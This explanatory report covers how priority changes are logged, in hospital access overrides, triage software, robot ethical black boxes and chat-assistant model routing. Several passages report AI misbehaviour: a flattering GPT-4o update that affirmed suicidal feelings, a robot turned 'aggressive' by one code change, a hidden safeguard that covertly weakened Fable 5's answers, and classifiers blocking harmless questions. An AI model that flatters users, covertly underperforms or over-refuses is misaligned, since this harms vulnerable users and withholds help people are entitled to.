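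Whenever scarcity affects a decision, the hospital could instead record which resource was short, who was waiting for it, and why one person got it. ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency preparedness, offers hospitals a template that covers allocation in both contingency and crisis conditions. The template is based partly on experience from the pandemic. According to it, earlier planning tended to emphasise formal triage teams and scoring systems. Writing these records would take time, which clinicians would often lack when they had the most to record. Software like the triage assistant could help, because it already has the list of candidates and could store their scores automatically.

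### Breaking the glass

Electronic patient records usually limit access by role. A nurse might be able to open the records of patients on one ward but not those of a colleague being treated elsewhere. These limits protect privacy but can be dangerous in an emergency, for example when an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty has no permission to see their allergy records. Many systems therefore include an override called "break the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

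A typical override works as follows:

1. The system warns the clinician that they do not normally have access to the record and that it will log the override.
2. The clinician confirms the request and gives a reason, either by choosing from a list or by typing one.
3. The system opens the record and logs the clinician's identity, the patient, the time and the stated reason.
4. A privacy officer or manager later reviews the entry and can ask the clinician to explain it.

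The override briefly changes the priority between privacy and fast treatment. The warning displays this change, and the log entry records it along with some evidence of what triggered it. That evidence is only the clinician's own claim, but a reviewer can compare it with other hospital data. For instance, if the stated reason is "emergency admission", the admissions system should show that the patient arrived at about that time.

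In the United States, section 164.312(b) of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the organisations it covers to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. This audit-control standard applies to ordinary access as well as overrides, and it does not specify what each log entry must contain. ASTM, an international standards body, publishes a more detailed specification for audit and disclosure logs in health information systems.

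Logging is of little use if overrides become routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied extensively on exceptions to its normal access rules. They concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

Review fails when staff use an exception constantly, partly because there are too many uses to check. If each override takes five minutes to check, a hospital with 20 a month needs less than two hours of reviewer time. A hospital with 20,000 needs about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for roughly ten people. Without that many reviewers, it will check a small sample or nothing, and an employee who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity is unlikely to be caught.

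Frequent overrides also make the log less informative. A rare override is a reason to look more closely, but this no longer works if most clinicians override access limits every day to do their jobs. Staff who see the same warning many times a day have good cause to click through it, and they may select whichever reason is quickest. The reviewer then has a long list of entries marked "patient care" that look the same whether or not the access was justified.

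If physiotherapists keep overriding the limits to see patients on other wards, the rule no longer fits their work, and stricter warnings would not solve that. The hospital should probably give them routine access to those patients, which would leave fewer overrides and make them easier to investigate. Similarly, if a triage assistant spent half the year in crisis care, either its trigger is too sensitive and should be adjusted, or the hospital is permanently short of beds and should stop treating the shortage as an emergency.

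Software can reduce the reviewers' work by matching each access with appointments, admissions and staff rosters. If the patient had an appointment with the clinician that morning, the access has a likely explanation, and the reviewers can concentrate on cases with no apparent connection. Matching can miss misuse by someone who is treating the patient. It can also flag legitimate work that nobody scheduled, so a person still has to decide the unexplained cases.

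Some regulators also expect hospitals to check the logs before anyone complains. In *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) tells all care providers to follow up their logs systematically and to design systems that let them check whether only authorised staff have seen patient data. This matters because patients rarely know that someone has opened their record.

### In the Moment: priorities as a software setting

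In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), studies software for difficult medical triage decisions in which experts disagree. Its developers describe a decision-maker by a set of attributes, each measuring how much weight that person gives a particular consideration. The software takes this profile as input and tries to decide as that person would. The profile works somewhat like the triage assistant's weights on urgency and survival benefit, but a language model has to interpret it.

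*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a dataset for this kind of work. Each scenario has some background, a question and several possible answers, which the researchers labelled as high or low in an attribute such as risk aversion. They chose six attributes from earlier literature and interviews with medical triage experts: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

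A later tool, *ALIGN* (2025), lets a user select a decision-maker and a target profile. It then loads a matching system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the question. In one scenario, a thief is more seriously injured than another patient, and the baseline model, which has no target profile, treats the thief first for that reason. The user can compare this choice with that of a model set to high moral desert, which is meant to give weight to what patients deserve.

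The programme's evaluation team tested whether military medical staff trusted software that shared their priorities. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes:

- merit focus: how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus: how far someone prioritises patients from their own military unit
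- personal safety: how far someone prioritises their own safety in the face of danger
- search or stay: how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the patients already found

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reports results for up to 64. Participants first made decisions that were used to measure their own attributes. They then saw decisions made by software aligned with their profile, by baseline software, and by software deliberately set to match their profile poorly, and rated their trust in each.

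Participants trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect was clearer when participants had to choose which software to delegate decisions to, and they chose the aligned version over the baseline 85% of the time.

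McVay and colleagues report that the aligned version matched its target significantly better than the baseline did, both on all four single attributes and on combined profiles taken from real participants. The difference held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. This is evidence that the profile changes decisions in the intended direction, but not that the software follows it in every case.

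An explicit profile is much easier to log than a clinician's unstated priorities. The system could store the profile with each decision, along with who selected it and when. A reviewer could then run the same case with another profile and see whether the choice of patient changed. The Minnesota clinician's choice between a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old left no comparable setting to examine.

In the evaluation, the profile came from a person's measured preferences rather than from evidence about a particular emergency, so it would not show whether it suited the circumstances. A hospital using such software would still need to record why it chose one profile for a quiet night and another for a mass-casualty event.

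Trust is also an incomplete test of a good profile. Medics may trust software that shares their priorities even when those priorities are unfair, and may then be less inclined to check its decisions. The trust ratings came only from the people who would give treatment, but a wounded soldier from another unit would have a strong interest in knowing that the software was set to a high affiliation focus.

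## The ethical black box proposed for robots

When a robot injures someone, investigators need to know what it sensed, what it did and why. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight-data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, chose the name because they thought it would be unethical to deploy a robot without such a recorder.

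In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) were more specific about the internal data. They wanted the recorder to store the state of the robot's ethical governor so that an investigator could follow the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident.

### What an ethical governor does

An ethical governor is a software module that checks a robot's proposed actions against ethical rules and can block them. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed it for autonomous weapons. It works in four steps:

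1. The governor intercepts any command that would use lethal force.
2. It gathers information about the situation and puts it into logical form.
3. It checks the command against prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes it if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet.
4. If the command passes, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

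An unlawful strike could result from bad information, such as mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier, or from a badly written rule, and it would look the same either way. An investigator who can see what information the governor had and which rules it checked can tell these mistakes apart. Arkin's case studies did not test for bad information, because the researchers supplied the details with each scenario and assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately.

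A later system called ETHAN comes closer to having several value regimes. It chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft by ranking them according to the ethical principles they violate, and the ranking depends on the context. Its developers used model checking, a technique that examines every possible run of a program, to verify that ETHAN violates a principle only when all its other options are worse. This result does not show that ETHAN identifies the context correctly.

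A small change to such a module can reverse a robot's priorities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a humanoid robot help a second robot, standing in for a human player, choose between two buttons, one carrying a reward and the other a penalty. About once a second, the helper predicted and scored the outcomes of five possible actions, then took the highest-scoring action if the scores differed enough. The researchers changed one line of the scoring code to produce three kinds of behaviour.

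| Setting | What the score measures | Behaviour when the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's outcome | Points to the correct button |
| Egoistic | The robot's own outcome | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The player's outcome, with the sign reversed | Does nothing |

The player's outcome is 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. Suppose the buttons are one metre apart and the player is walking towards the wrong one. If the robot does nothing, d will be 0 and the outcome about 0.08. If it points to the correct button, d will be 1 and the outcome almost 1. The ethical robot therefore points, while the aggressive robot negates the outcomes and stands still because −0.08 is higher than almost −1.

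An ethical robot would also stand still if it misjudged the player's direction and predicted that she would reach the correct button. Videos of the two robots would look the same, but the ethical robot would have given inaction a score of almost 1 and the aggressive robot a score of −0.08. This is a good reason to record the scores and the scoring rule along with the robot's movements.

A robot's priorities can change without sabotage. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot might choose between a few preset ethics options, for example with more or less privacy. An investigator would then need to know which preset was active.

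### The 2022 draft standard

Winfield and Jirotka developed the idea further in the RoboTIPS research project. The project built model recorders for two robots, the e-puck and MIRO, before it published a draft standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents the draft, which covers robots that interact with people and is open to comments from other researchers.

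Data may flow from the robot to the recorder but never back, so the recorder can't affect the robot's operation. The robot therefore can't consult the recorder when a user asks "Why did you just do that?" The paper lists such explanations as a benefit of the recorder, but notes in a footnote that they would break the one-way rule.

The recorder holds three types of record:

- **Meta data:** a single record with the robot's name and manufacturer, and the contact details of the person responsible for it.
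- **Data data:** a single record with the number of stored robot data records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- **Robot data:** many records of what the robot sensed and did, which can include motor positions, battery level, sound clips, camera images and users' commands.

When the storage is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest. The draft suggests writing motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds. At that rate, a recorder with room for 10,000 records would keep less than six hours of data. If it stored the value regime only when the regime changed, it could overwrite that record while the regime was still active. Also storing the regime at regular intervals would avoid this.

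Every record ends with a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the record's contents. If a storage fault alters the record, the code will almost certainly no longer match. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic checksum but doesn't say which function to use. It also allows eight hexadecimal characters for the result, which can hold only 32 bits, so this part needs revision. A non-cryptographic checksum offers little protection against deliberate changes, because someone who edits a record can calculate a new code to match.

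The most useful field for explaining a robot's behaviour is "robot decision code and reason". It contains a four-digit code for the robot's next action and, if the manufacturer wishes, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". Manufacturers or operators choose what the codes mean.

The whole decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft by storing times, sensor readings and motor positions without storing a decision. The draft's example of a recording session has 17 robot data records, and none of them includes the decision field. The draft also has no field for a value regime or for the priorities behind a decision.

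### How the draft could carry a regime

The draft does let manufacturers define up to 99 fields, which could hold the regime and the evidence that triggered it. For example, a fictional care robot might have two regimes. In ordinary care, it puts the resident's privacy first and keeps its camera off in her bedroom. In an emergency, it puts her safety first, turns the camera on and calls her daughter. It switches to the emergency regime when it estimates at least an 80% chance that she has fallen.

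One night a heavy book drops from the bedside table, and the robot switches. Leaving out the record's label and size, its entry might look like this:

| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2026:03:14 | Date |
| ebbT | 02:14:07:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| botT | 02:14:07:000 | Time on the robot's clock |
| decC | 0310:possible fall | Decision to call the daughter, with the reason |
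| sysX | 01:emergency, previously ordinary | Active regime and the one before it |
| sysX | 02:fall estimate 0.84, threshold 0.80 | Triggering evidence |
| sysX | 03:priority rules version 2.3 | Rules that the robot applied |
| chkS | 5B19E0C4 | Checksum |

The decision field alone would explain the phone call, but not why the camera was on. The three manufacturer-defined fields, labelled sysX, show that the robot had changed its priorities and that its estimate was only just above the threshold. If the recorder also holds a camera frame from a few seconds later, showing the resident in bed and a book on the floor, an investigator can conclude that the robot was in the wrong regime.

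The manufacturer could instead write the regime into the text of the decision field. That would need no new fields, but the robot might go for hours without logging a decision. With either method, investigators would have to learn each manufacturer's codes, whereas a standard regime field would let them compare robots from different companies.

A robot can also fail to notice an emergency. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The recorder has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and that its own sensors were producing faulty data. A log of regime changes would have been empty, so the investigators needed this continuous data to see why the robot had carried on as normal. They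 needed a cleaner's account to find out what had damaged the robot's sensors. She had regularly wiped it with disinfectant, which was almost certainly the cause.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

RoboTIPS also staged accidents with real robots to test the recorder and the investigation process. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one held at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. It involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to assist movement, that helped the wearer bend and straighten their arms.

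Volunteers played the wearer, two supervisors, a manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. Only the wearer knew the whole scenario beforehand. Two more volunteers, who had not seen the accident, then investigated it.

In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul goes back to work without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton had stopped responding. His manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. In fact, the project team had deliberately disconnected the power.

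The recorder stored 12 data points every second. Six came from the muscle sensors on Paul's upper arms and the control signals for the exoskeleton's elbows. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every data point fell to zero at the time of the accident. This supported Paul's account. The data also showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion without the muscle readings.

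Even the zeros were ambiguous, since a faulty recorder could also have produced them. The investigators' debriefing led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. A regular entry for the active regime would similarly let investigators distinguish a regime that had not changed from a recorder that had stopped.

The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to interpret, and they had no exoskeleton expert on their team. They asked for a tool that could plot the data or play them back. In hindsight, they would have looked at the data before interviewing the witnesses, to ask better questions. But they saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it shows only part of what happened.

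Because the organisers staged the accident, they knew its cause and could check the investigators' answer. The exercise shows that a recorder can help settle a question on which witnesses disagree. It doesn't show how often that would happen, or how well the investigators would have done without the recorder, because no second team investigated without it. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, also co-wrote the 2020 framework behind the exercise, so this was not an independent test. The exoskeleton had no ethical governor or value regimes, so the exercise didn't test whether investigators could use such a recorder to identify a decision made under the wrong regime.

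### IEEE 7001 and developments since 2024

The draft transparency standard with separate levels for five audiences became IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, approved it in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and offers it for free (IEEE, 2022). One reason for writing it was the limited data from driverless cars. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could tell from the cars' event recorders what had gone wrong but not why.

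The standard applies to software as well as robots, so it could cover a triage assistant. In the draft version, each level sets a requirement that a system either meets or fails. Winfield and colleagues explain that level 1 reflects what people could already expect from a well-designed system, while some higher levels need methods that were still being researched. They suggest that a user might ask a care robot, "what would you do if I fell down?" If the robot answered that it would turn on the bedroom camera, the user would learn about the emergency regime before it was active. An investigator needs details of what led up to an accident and, ideally, of how the robot made its decisions internally.

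Charisi and colleagues expect that lawyers and expert witnesses will need to understand how a robot reaches an ethical decision, but warn that manufacturers may treat the process as proprietary.

Catalogues still listed IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001-2021) as active in 2026, and the American National Standards Institute's online store showed no amendments or corrections to it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, a related but separate international standard that classifies the information people need about AI systems, reached the final-draft stage in January 2025.

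The ethical black box has made less progress as a standard. The 2020 framework called for separate industry standards for driverless cars, healthcare robots and toys. University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that RoboTIPS presented its draft to robotics experts and policymakers at a meeting of a UK parliamentary group. But the 2024 exoskeleton paper still cites the 2022 draft, and there is no public sign of a second draft or of a standards body adopting the first.

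## Chat assistants that change models or rules on sensitive requests

The ethical black box is still largely a proposal, but chat assistants already switch models or rules for ordinary users. The system automatically checks a request or estimates something about the person who sent it. If it finds a possible risk, it passes the request to another model or applies stricter rules. Unlike patient A, who may never see the triage assistant's screen, the person affected is usually the one typing, so a notice in the chat can reach them.

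Since September 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both introduced switches between models or rules on sensitive requests. They made different choices about what to tell users, and Anthropic reversed one of its choices within two days.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could answer a ChatGPT message with a model other than the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It chose a model separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

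Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an update in spring 2025 had made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 arrived, people who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI presented the routing as protection for people in distress, but these users felt that OpenAI had replaced their chosen model without telling them.

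Users can easily miss a switch if the system shows it only when asked. They have to suspect a switch before they ask about it, and somebody in distress is unlikely to stop and check. Because the system chooses a model for each message, a user who asks which model is active learns which one is handling that question, and a different one may have written the previous reply. The user also has to trust the model's description of itself.

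It was also unclear what triggered the switch. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", whereas Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic. A user called Lex tested the system and found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did prompts about the model's own persona or awareness. Such tests suggest what triggered the router but can't establish how often it misrouted conversations.

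A paying subscriber reported on OpenAI's user forum, in a post called *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that they had selected GPT-4o, but after a while a more restricted model took over and kept answering, whatever the topic. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to the safety routing test, while the subscriber suspected a bug. A single complaint can't show who was right, but a label on each reply, with the reason for the switch, would have let both sides check whether the router was choosing a model separately for each message, as Turley said it did.

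OpenAI soon changed where it sent some of these messages. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its overview of safety measures as of October, explains that the router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI would now send those parts to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help came more quickly. A different model could therefore answer the same message a few weeks later. A log entry would need to name the model that answered, because "safety routing" alone would not distinguish the two.

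### Adult rules and under-18 rules

ChatGPT's age prediction is closer to a pure change of value regime because its purpose is to apply different rules to different people. In the October 2025 overview, OpenAI describes a long-term system it was building to predict whether a user is over or under 18. Users it identifies as under 18 automatically get a version of ChatGPT that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

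If the system cannot determine someone's age with confidence, or has incomplete information, it applies the under-18 rules. OpenAI promised adults secure ways to verify their age and unlock the adult features.

This default makes sense if applying adult rules to a minor does much more harm than applying under-18 rules to an adult. Suppose it does c times as much harm, and p is the estimated probability that the user is an adult. Adult rules then have an expected harm of c × (1 − p), and under-18 rules have an expected harm of p, so adult rules are better only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If c is 9, the system should be more than 90% sure that the user is an adult before it applies adult rules.

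A cautious threshold can put many adults under the wrong rules. OpenAI's overview does not give an error rate or list the signals behind the estimate, so the following figures are invented. Out of a million users, 900,000 are adults. The system applies under-18 rules to 95% of the minors and 5% of the adults. The rules then cover 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so almost a third of the people under them are adults.

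An adult misjudged as under 18 can correct the mistake by proving their age, without knowing why the system made it. That makes this mistake easier to correct than most wrong-regime decisions. But the adult has to know that the under-18 rules are active. Otherwise they might think a refusal applies to everyone and never try to verify their age. The Decoder reports a similar complaint about safety routing, which critics said blurred the line between child safety and general restrictions.

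Users can also lose some privacy if verification requires an official document. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned document checks only in certain regions at the time of the routing test. An adult might reasonably accept the under-18 rules rather than hand over a passport, so a low number of verifications would not prove that the system rarely mistakes adults for minors.

A 16-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult has less reason to complain than an adult it mistakes for a minor, so complaint counts would give a misleading picture of the system's accuracy. A useful record would also distinguish "identified as under 18" from "age uncertain, under-18 rules applied by default". In the first case the estimate may be wrong, while in the second the system may have had too little information, and a reviewer would ask whether the default was reasonable.

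### Codex and suspected cyberattacks

OpenAI gave users more information when it began rerouting requests in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has less cybersecurity capability.

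Monitoring is difficult because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might ask in order to fix the vulnerabilities and somebody else in order to exploit them. A log of the request would not resolve this, because the request does not show who is asking or what they plan to do.

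At first, only an early test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. OpenAI said its other Codex products would display one within days. The request logs of the API, the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models, also recorded which model had answered, so developers could compare it with the one they had requested.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. Users could report mistakes with a feedback command. They could also regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team.

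Users can send feedback to tell OpenAI that the monitor may have misjudged a particular request. They can also join trusted access, which gives the company better evidence about them so that it can apply different rules in future. A developer who joins regains access without anyone deciding whether the original flag was a mistake.

The early checks applied to whole accounts, so a flag could also affect a developer's later requests. OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. A regime record for Codex would have to include which requests a flag covers and when it expires, because a developer may be doing harmless work long after the activity that triggered the flag.

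OpenAI has stronger sanctions for its API. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber models. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models, and requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Customers can contact support to seek access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI notes that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so these suspensions do not necessarily replace the rerouting there.

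An error is easy to notice, but it can affect people who did nothing to cause it. A business that builds a product on the API can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users. OpenAI can then revoke one user's access, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the entire organisation, so other users lose the service because of someone else's requests. The error code doesn't identify those requests.

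### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking and biology capabilities. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that check requests for dangerous uses. In its launch post, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competitor), and that users would be told each time this happened.

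Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help developing frontier language models, including requests about distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips. The company feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The model's system card, a report on its tests and protections, said that the safeguard for these requests would not be visible to the user.

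Journalists gave different accounts of what this safeguard did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still responded but with limited effectiveness. Anthropic's own wording supports Fortune. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which states that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". It lists three methods that Anthropic might use instead:

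- **Prompt modification:** changing the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors:** adjusting the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning:** changing the model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters, or a small addition to them.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. This confirms that Anthropic was weakening Fable 5's own answers rather than replacing them with another model's.

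Anthropic had described the restriction on page 13 of the system card, although Engadget also reported that the documentation did not disclose it. Someone who had read the card would know that Fable 5 might give deliberately worse answers about training a language model, but could not tell whether a particular bad answer was deliberate, because the company concealed each use of the restriction.

Labeling or logging the model's name would not have revealed the change, because every weakened reply did come from Fable 5.

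The policy lasted two days. On 10 June, after an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change in a changelog.

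### What Claude now shows and stores

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a conversation with Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, falls back to another model, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the response identifying the model that answered. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

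The help page also lists the kinds of request that may trigger a fallback: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could be used for good or harm, distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models. It warns that the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, web search results and files. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with text that they did not write and may not have seen. For example, a student might upload a public health reading list without realising that one article on it discusses a dangerous virus. The category "biology" would give the student a clue but would not identify the article.

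Anthropic's rules also differ from one model to another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Opus 5 does not pass biology requests to another model. Anthropic is also considering "a range of account trust signals" as it refines these checks, so two people could send the same words and get different models.

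Software developers get a more detailed record. When a classifier blocks a request through Anthropic's API, the reply's "stop_reason" field has the value "refusal". A second field, "stop_details", can give a category and a short explanation. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, listed three categories at launch: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction", which covers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now also lists "frontier_llm", for requests that previously triggered the hidden safeguard.

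When a model refuses a request, API customers receive only the refusal unless they have chosen automatic fallback. With fallback, the reply names the model that answered, and the "usage.iterations" list shows each model that attempted the request. A marker in the reply can also show where one model stopped and another took over.

Some replies from the fallback model lack that marker. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later messages straight to the fallback model, and it doesn't mark those replies. If a classifier blocks the third message of ten and Opus 4.8 answers it and all the later ones, a developer who counts markers would find one fallback, although Opus wrote eight of the ten replies. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to rely on "usage.iterations". A streamed reply, which arrives piece by piece, also has no marker if the block came before the first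 piece.

When several AI agents work on one task, they can be running on two different models at the same time. Only the agent whose request is refused moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on Fable 5. A single banner for the whole task would then be wrong for some agents, so a developer needs a separate entry for each one.

The documented fields do not include the classifier's version, its score or the threshold it used. This gap matters because Anthropic has moved the thresholds several times. In June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier that would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier. A biology question that triggered a fallback in July might not have done so in September, and a reviewer would have to work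 out from the date which classifier was in use.

Anthropic also keeps records that users do not see. It requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models to be kept for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false alarms. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. This gives Anthropic evidence to investigate a complaint if the user complains before the records are deleted. But The Decoder also reports that Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally because of the retention rule.

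### How often Claude falls back

At launch, Anthropic reported that, based on early data, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That figure includes all fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 5% and 0.03% figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of traffic.

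An average can also hide large differences between users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could have met a fallback in nearly every session while a novelist met none. The company's own tests also show how much the type of work matters. The system card reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Fable 5 met a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts.

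Some early fallbacks were unhelpful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the day after the launch. The same question soon got a normal answer.

Such a fallback can happen even when the classifier works as intended. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier may have misjudged the circumstances by taking the protein question for dangerous research, or it may have correctly applied a faulty rule, with a margin that Anthropic had set too wide. The user sees the same notice either way, so only someone with access to the classifier's rules and score could tell which mistake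 had occurred.

Anthropic reports large improvements since then. In its own testing, the August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. These are also company figures. They show that users were interrupted less often, but not how many of the remaining interruptions were mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before.

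### The four cases compared

| | Shown to the user | Stored | Trigger disclosed | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Active model, only if the user asks | No user-accessible record in Turley's statement | Broad description: sensitive and emotional topics | Forum post and support contact in the case above; no appeal in Turley's statement |
| ChatGPT age prediction, October 2025 overview | No notice described in the overview | No record described in the overview | Estimated age under 18, or uncertain age; signals not listed | Adults can verify their age |
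| Codex rerouting, 2026 | Notice in the product, first in the command-line tool | Model that answered, in API request logs | Suspected cyber activity | Feedback command; identity check for trusted access |
| Claude Fable 5 after the reversal, June 2026 onwards | Notice of the switch and label with the model's name | Model that answered; through the API, also the refusal category and the models tried | Category, but not the score or threshold | Feedback; support; verification programmes |

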